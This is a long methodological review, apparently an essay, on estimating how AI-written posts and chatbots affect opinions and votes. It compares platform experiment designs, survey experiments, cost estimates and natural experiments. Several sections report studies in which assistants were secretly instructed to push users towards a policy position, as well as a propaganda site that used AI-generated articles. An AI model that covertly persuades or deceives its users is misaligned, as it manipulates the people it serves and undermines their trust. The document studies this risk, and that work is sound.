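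The corrected estimates were close to the benchmark on all three outcomes, which is good evidence for the method in this setting. The benchmark isn't perfect, though, because each market had only a third of the platform's creators and viewers.

The warning about competition also applies to AI content, but the 56% figure doesn't, and the correction would need changes. Zhan and colleagues assume that a viewer responds to a given video in the same way whichever algorithm chose it, which is reasonable when viewers can't see the algorithm. But an AI tool changes the video itself, so the model in step 3 would need separate predictions for AI-made and other posts. The tool might also affect which posts reach the final 15, whereas the new algorithm operated only after that stage. To study persuasion, an evaluator would also have to replace engagement with survey answers, which platforms don't have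 for most views.

The simple comparison sometimes needs no correction. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024) prove in *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* that it is unbiased if the treatment changes only how people respond to an item, and the ranking neither differs between the groups nor reacts to those responses. A feed that ranks posts by predicted likes is unlikely to meet these conditions.

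The direction of the bias depends on how the ranking reacts to items that do well. Zhu and colleagues show that when a platform slows these items down, as it may do to make an advertiser's budget last all day, the test understates the effect of a treatment that improves performance. If a feed instead gives extra reach to posts with early likes, the test would probably overstate the benefit of a tool that attracts likes.

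### Randomising viewers helps, but they share an algorithm

The platform can avoid much of the competition by randomly assigning viewers to two groups. It would prepare an AI and a human version of each post, then show one group only the AI versions and the other only the human versions. The two versions would then not compete for the same viewers' attention.

*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer this. In their model of a booking market, randomising the scarcer side reduces the bias from competition. It also loses little precision, because the number of bookings depends on the scarcer side regardless of the size of the other side. On a busy feed, viewers' attention is usually scarcer than posts. The analogy is loose, because only one customer can book each listing but any number of people can view a post.

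Even when viewers are randomised, the groups can still affect each other through the recommender. If viewers in the AI group like a certain kind of post, the recommender learns from their likes and may show more such posts to the comparison group. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

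Brennan and colleagues looked for spillover in a test on a large recommender system that boosted new content in a quarter of countries. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with new content rose more where viewing habits were similar to those in the boosted countries. The system had apparently learned from the boosted countries' data which new items to recommend elsewhere. This is only a correlation across countries, and they don't present it as rigorous proof.

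A platform can train a separate copy of the algorithm on each group's data. But each copy then learns from less data and makes worse recommendations, and the drop in quality may be larger for one copy than the other. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, separating the data usually reduced the bias but sometimes created one in the opposite direction.

### Four ways to keep the groups apart

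When a platform has to randomise creators, it can use one of four designs to limit the competition between groups.

| Design | How to test an AI writing tool | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sub-markets (double-sided) | Split creators and viewers into closed markets and give the tool to every creator in one of them | Viewers have fewer good posts to choose from |
| Randomised clusters | Give the tool to all creators in randomly chosen communities that mostly view their own members' posts | Fewer independent units, and leaks between communities |
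| Switching over time (switchback) | Turn the tool on and off for everyone in randomly chosen periods | Effects that last into the next period |
| Counterfactual interleaving | Rank all posts as if everyone had the tool, and again as if nobody did, then merge the lists | Small groups, or clashes over positions |

Researchers have often treated separate sub-markets as the standard for judging other designs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Price of Isolation* that separation itself changes what people do. Their team at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran a test without any treatment on a short-video platform. Two groups, each with 10% of viewers, saw new and little-known posts from either 70% or 10% of creators. With the smaller selection, people spent 12.3% less time on these posts and watched 19.0% fewer to the end. In a market with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing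 time for these posts was 29.8% lower. The losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large, partly because people watched slightly more established content.

If both markets are equally small, most of this loss cancels out when an evaluator compares them. But the result then applies to a feed with a weaker selection of posts than the real one. An AI-made post might do well there only because the best human-made post on the subject is in the other market.

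Shen and colleagues also estimate that, to keep a loss below ε, each market needs a share (1 − ε)^α of all creators and viewers, where they fitted α to each outcome. Keeping the loss of viewing time under 5% requires 0.95^14.9 ≈ 47% per market, so an experiment with two markets would take up almost the whole platform. For videos watched to the end, the same limit requires 0.95^9.2 ≈ 62% per market, which is impossible with two markets. These figures are rough, and the formula may underestimate losses in small markets. It predicted a 21% loss of viewing time in the 2% market, but the observed loss was 30%.

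A less drastic design randomises creators and viewers but lets them mix, and shows the AI version only when both are in the treatment group. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) compares fully treated pairs with fully untreated ones and uses the mixed pairs to correct for competition. In its model of a marketplace, this estimate is too low when the true effect is small, while an existing estimate is too high. An evaluator could report both as a rough range.

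Randomizing whole communities keeps each viewer's selection of posts intact but requires far more people. Suppose each community has 1,000 members and 1% of the variance in opinions lies between communities. The required sample is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11 times as large. Detecting an effect the size of covert chatbot persuasion would take about 150,000 people per group, in 150 communities, instead of 13,600. The communities also have to be fairly self-contained. Zhan and colleagues couldn't use this design because the creators and viewers on Weixin Channels were too interconnected.

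Switching the tool on and off over time works for outcomes that end quickly, such as clicks, but poorly for persuasion. Someone who changes their mind on Monday, when the tool is on, may still hold the new opinion on Tuesday, when it is off, and Monday's posts may still be circulating. Brennan and colleagues add that the whole platform has to take part for short periods, which platforms dislike.

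Counterfactual interleaving, the most intricate of the four methods, merges a ranking where everyone has the AI tool with one where no one does. A treatment-group post that comes third in the first ranking goes third in the merged feed, while comparison-group posts take their positions from the second ranking. Platforms developed the method to test ranking algorithms, and it is easy to score every post with two algorithms. To test an AI tool, they would also need an AI version of every post.

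Posts from the two groups are sometimes assigned the same position. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) describes how Facebook Marketplace kept such conflicts rare by putting only about 1% of sellers in the test. Smaller platforms can't detect much with so few sellers. With larger groups, giving each conflicting post an equal chance at the position can bias the result, especially if one group is much bigger than the other.

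Interleaving can also fail when the ranking reacts to earlier results. Zhu and colleagues used it at Tencent to test a gentler way of correcting ad scores that had proved too high or too low. The test showed a 27% fall in views (interval 15% to 38%), although simulations had consistently favoured the new method. The researchers attribute this to feedback, in which the treated ads kept higher scores early in the day, fell further short of their predicted results, and so received larger downward corrections later. They had no separate markets in which to confirm this, but the two groups' average corrections did start nearly equal and drift apart during the day. Other evaluators can run the same check by scoring both groups with the same algorithm throughout a test.

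The best design depends on how the groups affect each other. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compared designs on public datasets with artificial interference added. Its method selected randomising users for one set of ads, randomising clusters for a short-video platform, and switching between conditions over time for another recommender. These choices are illustrations more than rules, because they depend on the weights the paper gave to bias, precision and cost.

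### Can trials on individuals reveal effects on a society?

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue more broadly that trials which randomise individuals can't reliably measure what social media does to a whole society. They compare society to a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Either way, the two groups look the same, and the researchers wrongly conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

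AI-written posts could have effects of this kind. If enough of them changed which subjects newspapers cover, people who never saw the posts would read the same newspapers as people who did, and a trial would show no difference between the two groups.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply the argument to Meta's experiments around the 2020 election. Participants with altered feeds still saw posts from friends who had the usual algorithm, which influenced what those friends chose to share. The experiments also removed features that people had used for years, and Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest that removing a feature doesn't necessarily undo its effects. To avoid the first problem, researchers would have to assign whole networks of friends and family to the same treatment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no trial that has done this.

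The argument is a good reason not to treat a null result from a small trial as proof that AI content is harmless, but a weaker reason to expect large hidden effects. A grid fails because it has a breaking point, and we can't infer from the comparison whether public opinion has one. Interference can also make the collective effect smaller than the individual one. For example, the AI tool raised individual users' reach by 27% but did not increase collective reach.

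Piccardi and colleagues call experiments on real feeds the "gold standard" for measuring the effects of changes to social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject that label but still want trials to measure small-scale effects, which researchers can then build into models of how content spreads. In their example, trials found that Community Notes reduced sharing considerably, but a model that included this result predicted little change in how many people saw misinformation, because posts spread before the notes appeared. Later observational studies supported this prediction.

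Individual-level trials also directly answer some practical questions, such as what one more campaign by a health agency would do if everything else stayed the same. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes such local interventions from global ones, which change things for everybody, and is less critical of trials than some earlier work. But it warns that using individual-level trials to judge global interventions requires strong assumptions, and that even trials on whole clusters have shortcomings.

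An evaluator can test whether scale matters by varying how many creators in each community get the AI tool, which is called a saturation design. Suppose 10% get it in some randomly chosen communities and 90% in others. If the tool only moves views around, as in the tram example, posts by creators without it will average 9.7 views in the 10% communities and 8.0 in the 90% communities, while the average for all posts stays at 10. The evaluator can then survey residents and compare both groups with communities where nobody has the tool. If each additional user had the same effect on opinion, the shift from the no-tool communities would be nine times as large at 90% as at 10%. A smaller ratio would suggest that the posts crowd each other out, and a larger one that their effects build on each other.

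## Check survey-experiment results against ordinary use

Researchers pay participants in a survey experiment for their attention, so the content doesn't have to compete for it. The experiment can give a sound estimate of the effect per exposure, but only for people who have agreed to give their attention, and usually only for the first few minutes after exposure.

To predict the same message's effect in ordinary use, an evaluator also has to know whom it would reach, how often, and how much of it they would take in, as well as what competing messages they would see and how long the effect would last.

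### What the large survey experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move them by 15.9.

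These figures are for conversations. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. An evaluator predicting the effect of an AI-written post should therefore start from a figure about 30% lower.

Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging, but the participants had already set aside time for a paid survey.

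Conversation length matters because the AI persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. In the later study with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the version limited to human speed and length. The limited version was 4.2 points less persuasive. A short post or a passing remark has room for even fewer claims.

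The result also depends on the model and topic, so an experiment with one model arguing one side can't represent AI persuasion in general. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least, and that arguments for a policy (the Democratic position) worked much better than arguments against it.

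All of these effects fade. The table combines the two studies above with results from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and from a pilot by Velez and colleagues.

| Persuasion | Time until the later survey | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with GPT-4o about UK politics | One month | 36–42% |
| Chatbot arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
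| AI in the study with elite debaters | Five to ten months | About 14% |
| Chatbot covertly defending social media | Three weeks, then nine weeks | 58%, then 16% |

The share of the effect that remains also depends on how the outcome is measured. The 57% figure comes from an index of three questions, each answered on a five-point scale. When the researchers counted only whether people supported the tuition policy, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so 38% of it remained.

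### How to combine exposure, acceptance and cost

The tuition experiment belongs to a study by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, whose framework separates receiving a message from accepting it. Their cost estimates come from a simple formula:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / (lasting survey effect × share of it that carries over to ordinary use)

They estimated the lasting effect at 5 percentage points for both a chatbot conversation and a human-made video. To find out what a conversation costs, they bought ads on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68.

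| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed carry-over | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot on Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here because of the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would survive in a real YouTube campaign. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident. For the chatbot, they assumed the whole effect would survive.

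With the median answer, a vote won by video costs about $7, far less than one won by chatbot. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survives too, its cost per vote rises to between $340 and $530. A chatbot conversation costs about 48 to 74 times as much as a view of the video, so the chatbot is cheaper per vote only if its effect survives at more than 48 to 74 times the video's rate. People who choose to start a conversation may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end, so 14% could be too low for chatbots. But 100% is probably too high, since the Meta figures include conversations in which the user made only one statement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

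The evidence is stronger for the conclusion that chatbots are hard to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 made two or more statements to the chatbot. If the ad reached 130 million Americans and the same share responded, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations. With an effect of 5 percentage points per conversation, that would yield about 57,000 votes.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

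Chen and colleagues had to guess how much of a survey effect carries over to ordinary use, but Velez and colleagues measured both effects in the same experiment, on the same issue. In the summer of 2026, they emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a new AI assistant. The assistant offered web search, voice chat and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and people could import their preferences from another chatbot.

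For the first four weeks, participants used the assistant for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get to know and trust it. Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

| Group | People | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Assistant argued against their view of universal basic income | Chat about autumn |
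| Overt | 632 | Ordinary assistant | One openly persuasive chat about universal basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary assistant | Chat about autumn |

Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The covert assistant could raise it at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it seemed natural.

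Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of universal basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested economic topics on its home page. They made both changes for all three groups so that the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had taken part in at least one conversation that mentioned universal basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

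The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (interval 0.305 to 0.412). These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. In both groups, 81% answered the final survey, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the difference.

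### Why low exposure explains only part of the gap

The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole covert group, including the 40% who never encountered the topic. Dividing by the share who did gives

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per exposed participant.

This assumes that the covert instruction affected opinions only through conversations that mentioned universal basic income, and that the comparison groups received no similar arguments. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the instruction also changed how the assistant talked about taxes or unemployment in other conversations.

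Velez and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, 0.068 SD, because they count only conversations in which the assistant argued the side it had been given. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. By either calculation, exposed participants moved less than a fifth as far as people who had the overt conversation, so low exposure does not fully explain the smaller effect in the covert group.

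The covert messages were also much weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming universal basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one.

Repetition didn't clearly increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would come up. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. This is only weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, because the interval for the change in effect per standard deviation of predicted exposure runs from −0.045 to 0.038, and the upper end is larger than the average effect.

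Timing probably explains some of the gap too. Participants rated the policy minutes after the overt conversation, but days or weeks after most of the covert ones. Among the 24% who had a suitable opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD. These people may differ from the rest, since they were in this subgroup because of how they used the assistant.

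A fairer comparison would measure the overt effect after a delay as well. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect had faded to 40% of its initial size, as GPT-4o's did in a month, it would have been about 0.14 SD, which is 2.5 times the covert effect per exposed person instead of six times. This adjustment is probably too large, because many participants first encountered the topic in the last three weeks.

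The assistant could covertly persuade people when they discussed the subject it had been instructed on. In a pilot during the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to it about social media. They randomly instructed the assistant either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account, and participants couldn't see the instruction. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect was still 0.10 SD three weeks later, but after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. The pilot wasn't preregistered, and it compared a biased assistant with a balanced one, so the effect relative to no conversation may differ. The hidden instruction in the pilot had five times the effect of the later one, probably because participants had been paid to bring up the subject.

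### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their experiment is good evidence for this when a company secretly tells its chatbot to promote a policy its users rarely mention, but weaker evidence for the claim about AI persuasion in general.

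They tested only one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to move. The effect might well be smaller for abortion or immigration, and those topics would also come up less often. The payments probably also increased exposure. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. They were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled.

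The mentions were brief by choice, and a less cautious company could have its assistant argue at greater length, train the model to persuade, or steer its web searches towards one side. Velez and colleagues reply that users would notice and leave. Even with the restrained version, participants felt 0.13 SD more strongly that the assistant was trying to persuade them and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. But it isn't clear that they used it less during the experiment, since the difference was 4 fewer messages per person, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more.

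The experiment also involved no ranking algorithm. The assistant had to wait for a user to mention money or work, whereas a feed can show a post about universal basic income to someone who has never mentioned it. The 60% exposure rate therefore doesn't apply to feeds. Neither does the effect per exposed person, because people can scroll past a post in a second, and it may come from a stranger rather than an assistant they have used for weeks.

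The biggest gap in the argument concerns people who choose to ask chatbots for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter who asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor and was told to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

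Politics is a small part of what people use chatbots for. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026, and that 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Holding a primary election raised the share of political conversations in a state by about 20%. Velez and colleagues cite a later Anthropic analysis in which requests for a voting recommendation were about 0.01% of conversations. In that analysis, elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of conversations, but politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%, so the share depends heavily on what counts as political.

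A small share of conversations can involve a meaningful share of voters. If each user has 100 conversations before an election, and 0.01% of all conversations are requests for a voting recommendation, then as many as 1% of users ask for one. These people want the answer, so they read it, as paid participants in a survey experiment do, and some will act on it within days. A survey result might predict the effect on them fairly well, or even understate it.

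Velez and colleagues argue that political questions probably come mostly from users who already follow politics closely and are therefore harder to persuade. This argument is more convincing for someone debating immigration than for someone who has never heard of the candidates for county judge. To test this, researchers could recruit people who plan to ask a chatbot about their ballot, randomly give them either a recommendation or balanced information, and ask afterwards how they voted.

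### How to report a range

A single projection hides how much depends on guesswork. An evaluator can start from

average effect on all voters = survey effect × share reached × share that carries over × share that lasts

and give each input a low, middle and high value. The table does this for an invented campaign that uses a chatbot to promote a ballot measure. The survey effects run from roughly that of a small open model to that of the most persuasive combination in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The carry-over values are the experts' answers about YouTube ads, and the shares that last come from the follow-up surveys described earlier. The low and middle values for reach are invented, and the high one is the 60% that Velez and colleagues achieved with paid users.

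| Input | Low | Middle | High | Average effect if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey effect | 6 points | 10 points | 16 points | 0.07 to 0.18 points |
| Share of voters reached | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.03 to 0.34 points |
| Share that carries over | 1% | 14% | 60% | 0.01 to 0.48 points |
| Share left on voting day | 15% | 40% | 60% | 0.04 to 0.17 points |

With every input at its middle value, the campaign raises support by 10 × 0.20 × 0.14 × 0.40 ≈ 0.11 points. The last column shows where better evidence would help most. Another survey experiment would reduce the uncertainty only in the first row, while the carry-over and the reach are far more uncertain. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that eight persuasion strategies differed little in their effect on signing, and suggested that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

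Multiplying all the low values gives 0.0005 points and all the high values 3.5 points, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. It is better to have a computer draw each input at random thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 90% of the results. If two inputs probably rise together, their draws should be correlated. For instance, people who pay more attention may also remember the message for longer.

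Velez and colleagues' results provide a check on how much of a survey effect carries over to ordinary use. If their survey effect of 0.36 SD had carried over fully, 60% exposure would have produced an effect of 0.216 SD. They found 0.034 SD, or 16% of that, and the upper end of their interval implies 32%. The 16% already includes some fading, so an evaluator who uses it shouldn't also subtract the full loss from fading. It is close to the experts' 14%, but that is probably a coincidence because the experts were judging video ads.

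The formula also compares the campaign with no campaign at all. If the AI replaces human persuaders, its added effect is only the difference between the two. In the study with elite debaters, AI's lead over humans had fallen to 1.5 points after five to ten months (interval 0.5 to 2.4). If opponents use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, the two campaigns may largely cancel out. An evaluator should report these cases separately instead of averaging them into the range.

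The effect on people who seek advice also needs a separate estimate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 users ask how to vote and move by 10 points, while the other 990 see only passing mentions and move by 0.3. The first group contributes 100 points and the second 297, so 1% of users account for about a quarter of the total effect. An evaluator who measured only the effect of passing mentions would miss that quarter.

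## Use natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event or rule outside the researchers' control changes who sees a message for reasons unrelated to people's opinions, and researchers compare the people it affected with people it didn't. Researchers who randomise feeds can usually reach only a few thousand volunteers, whereas an event can change what a whole country sees. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that natural experiments have found relatively consistently that social media increases hate crimes, lowers trust or increases polarisation. Those studies estimate the effect of social media as a whole, so an evaluator can't apply their results to one message or to AI-made content.

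### Compare before and after with an unaffected group

Suppose two towns are each debating a tram line. A platform launches an AI tool that writes posts for local campaigns, but a licensing dispute keeps it out of the second town. Researchers measure support for the line just before the launch and again a month later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the tool | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
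| Town without it | 46% | 49% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the tool is 4 − 3 = 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of any lasting difference between the towns and of anything that affected both equally, such as a rise in petrol prices. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that support in the first town would also have risen by 3 points without the tool.

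Nobody can observe the first town without the tool, but researchers can check whether the two towns moved together in earlier months. If the first had already been gaining a point a month on the second, the tool probably did nothing. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) runs this check week by week. In one version, it compares X users whose posts received a public correction with users whose posts had a fairly high-scoring note that X never displayed. No weekly difference was significant before the correction, which supports the comparison, and none was significant afterwards. But if each earlier estimate has a margin of error of 2 points, the check can easily miss a trend large enough to explain a 1-point effect.

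The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the change being studied. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares how commenting changed in ordinary and adult Reddit communities after Google introduced AI-written search summaries. The adult communities are a promising comparison group because the summaries draw on ordinary communities but exclude adult ones. Google's rule determines which group a community belongs to, so self-selection is less of a worry. But people who comment in both kinds of community could spread the effect to the adult ones.

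### Compare cases just above and below a cut-off

Suppose a feed shows an AI-written post only to users whose predicted interest is at least 50 out of 100. Users who score 49 are nearly identical to users who score 50, but only the second group sees the post. If 51% of the first group and 53% of the second agree with its claim afterwards, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

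The main assumption is that nobody can sort themselves to one side of the line. If enthusiasts learned the rule and clicked on enough tram posts to reach 50, the people just above the line would differ from those just below it. Researchers can look for sorting by counting the users at each score and checking for an unusual cluster next to the line. They should also check that opinions measured before users saw the post don't jump at the line.

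Exposure may not jump from 0% to 100% at the line. If 10% of users just below the line see the post through friends, and 60% of users just above it see the post, exposure rises by 50 percentage points. A 2-point difference in the outcome then implies an effect of 2 / 0.50 = 4 points per exposed person. This estimate applies only to people near the line, who are neither the most nor the least interested users.

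Few outsiders can see the scores a feed uses to rank posts, but X publishes enough data for them to study Community Notes. X generally displays a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compares posts whose notes scored on either side of that threshold and estimates that displaying a note doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) finds no clear jump in reposts or likes at the same threshold. Both results could be right, since a post may collect most of its reposts before a note appears.

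*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found an unusual number of notes with final scores between 0.39 and 0.40, and X had displayed 77.9% of them at some point. A researcher who relied on final scores would count them all as never shown and so understate the effect of displaying a note. The researcher could avoid this mistake by using each note's score at the time X decided whether to display it.

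Promotion of notes may also change at the cutoff. X's official Community Notes account promotes some high-scoring notes, which could affect readers separately from the note under the post. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) adjusted for note scores and concluded that this promotion had no significant effect on the emotions in replies.

The score cutoff for displaying a note could also be used to study AI-written content. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the notes that X displays. Comparing AI notes with human ones would be unfair. The AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Comparing AI notes just above the cutoff with those just below it would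 avoid that problem and estimate the effect of displaying an AI-written correction.

### Use an instrument that shifts exposure

An instrument is something that changes people's exposure to a message but has no other connection to their opinions. Suppose a platform applies a ranking change to a random half of its accounts. In that half, 30% of users see an AI-written post, compared with 10% in the other half, and agreement with the post is 40.6% instead of 40.0%. Then

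effect per exposed person = difference in agreement / difference in exposure = 0.6 / 0.20 = 3 points.

This is the same correction researchers use when only some participants keep to their assigned feed, so the result applies only to people who saw the post because of the ranking change.

*Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2016) lists three conditions for a valid instrument. The instrument must be associated with exposure, which researchers can check directly. It must be unrelated to unmeasured factors that affect both exposure and outcome, which random assignment ensures. Finally, it must affect the outcome only through exposure, which is the hardest condition to defend on a platform.

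If the ranking change also promoted other posts about the tram line, and those raised agreement by 0.3 points, only the remaining 0.3 points came from the AI-written post. The answer falls by half:

(0.6 − 0.3) / 0.20 = 1.5 points.

Dividing by the increase in exposure magnifies such errors. Every 0.1 points of the ranking change's effect that come through another path add 0.5 points to the estimate here, and would add 5 points if the ranking change had raised exposure by only 2 percentage points.

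To check whether a ranking change affected opinions other than through the post, researchers can look at people whose exposure to the post could not have changed, such as users who had already blocked the account that published it. If the ranking change shifted their opinions too, something other than the post was responsible. These users may react unusually to the other content, so the check is better at detecting such an effect than at measuring its size.

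A natural experiment can also be too small to detect a small effect. Without baseline answers, a study needs about 105,000 survey answers in each half to detect a difference between 40.0% and 40.6% with 80% power.

Researchers can use official election results to measure outcomes without paying for a survey. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz compared US counties whose Twitter use differed because of early adopters at a 2007 festival. They estimate that Twitter lowered the Republican vote share in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They also show that these differences in Twitter use were unrelated to election results before Twitter existed. This supports their estimate, but counties with many early adopters might still have changed politically after 2007 for other reasons.

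### Reuse the random variation that platforms create

In 2019 Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles of MIT proposed a research agenda for measuring how manipulation on social media affects elections. MIT Sloan's *New MIT paper published in "Science" outlines plan to fight election interference* (2019) lists its four steps:

1. Catalogue people's exposure to manipulative messages.
2. Combine this with data on how they voted.
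3. Estimate how the messages changed their behaviour.
4. Calculate the combined effect on election outcomes.

*A 4-step plan for fighting social media manipulation in elections*, by Somers, reports a proposal whose third step is for researchers to use the tests of designs and algorithms that platforms already run. These tests randomly change what people see, so some users see more of a manipulative campaign than others by chance.

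*Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) describes a way to combine many randomized tests. A single test usually changes exposure to several kinds of content at once, so its effect on the outcome can't be attributed to any one kind. But if many tests change the mix in different ways, a regression across all their groups can separate the effect of each kind. This requires at least as many test groups as kinds of content, and the tests must affect the outcome only through things the researchers measured.

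Most routine tests have tiny effects, which creates another problem. Even when a test changes nothing, one group will contain slightly more enthusiasts by chance, and therefore have slightly higher exposure and agreement. In the simplest case,

remaining bias = selection bias × share of the variation in exposure between groups that is due to chance.

With 10,000 people per group and 10% exposure, chance makes exposure vary between groups by about 0.3 percentage points. If the tests also shift exposure by about 0.3 points, half of the selection bias remains, so a post with no persuasive effect and a selection bias of 28 points would appear to have an effect of 14 points. If the tests shift exposure by about 3 points, the false effect falls to 0.3 points. Adding more tests of the same size and strength doesn't reduce the bias.

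Peysakhovich and Eckles therefore discard groups in which exposure changed no more than chance could explain. They choose how strict to be by estimating effects from half of each group and checking how well the estimates predict outcomes in the other half. They tested this in simulations based on 798 Facebook test groups, in which they set the true effects. The standard instrumental variables method removed over 70% of the error in a naive comparison, and discarding weak groups removed more.

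Researchers have carried out only parts of the agenda. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers much of the first two steps for one campaign. It examines how exposure in 2016 related to attitudes and voting, but because of self-selection, that relationship isn't necessarily an effect. For the third step, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from randomly chosen feeds in 2020, but most political ads aren't covert manipulation. For the fourth, the closest work is the study of vaccine links on Facebook, which multiplied views by effects measured in surveys, but the outcome was intentions to get vaccinated instead of votes.

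None of these studies reused a platform's routine tests. Outsiders need the platform's cooperation to do so, and Aral and Eckles warned that privacy laws could complicate or outlaw keeping the necessary data. According to MIT IDE's *Sinan Aral on the Threats of Social Media Manipulation on Elections* (2019), they also wanted to study indirect effects on campaign messages and the news. Tests that randomise individual users would mostly miss these effects.

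### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023, collected before the exposure. The site began using AI on 20 September, when one article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

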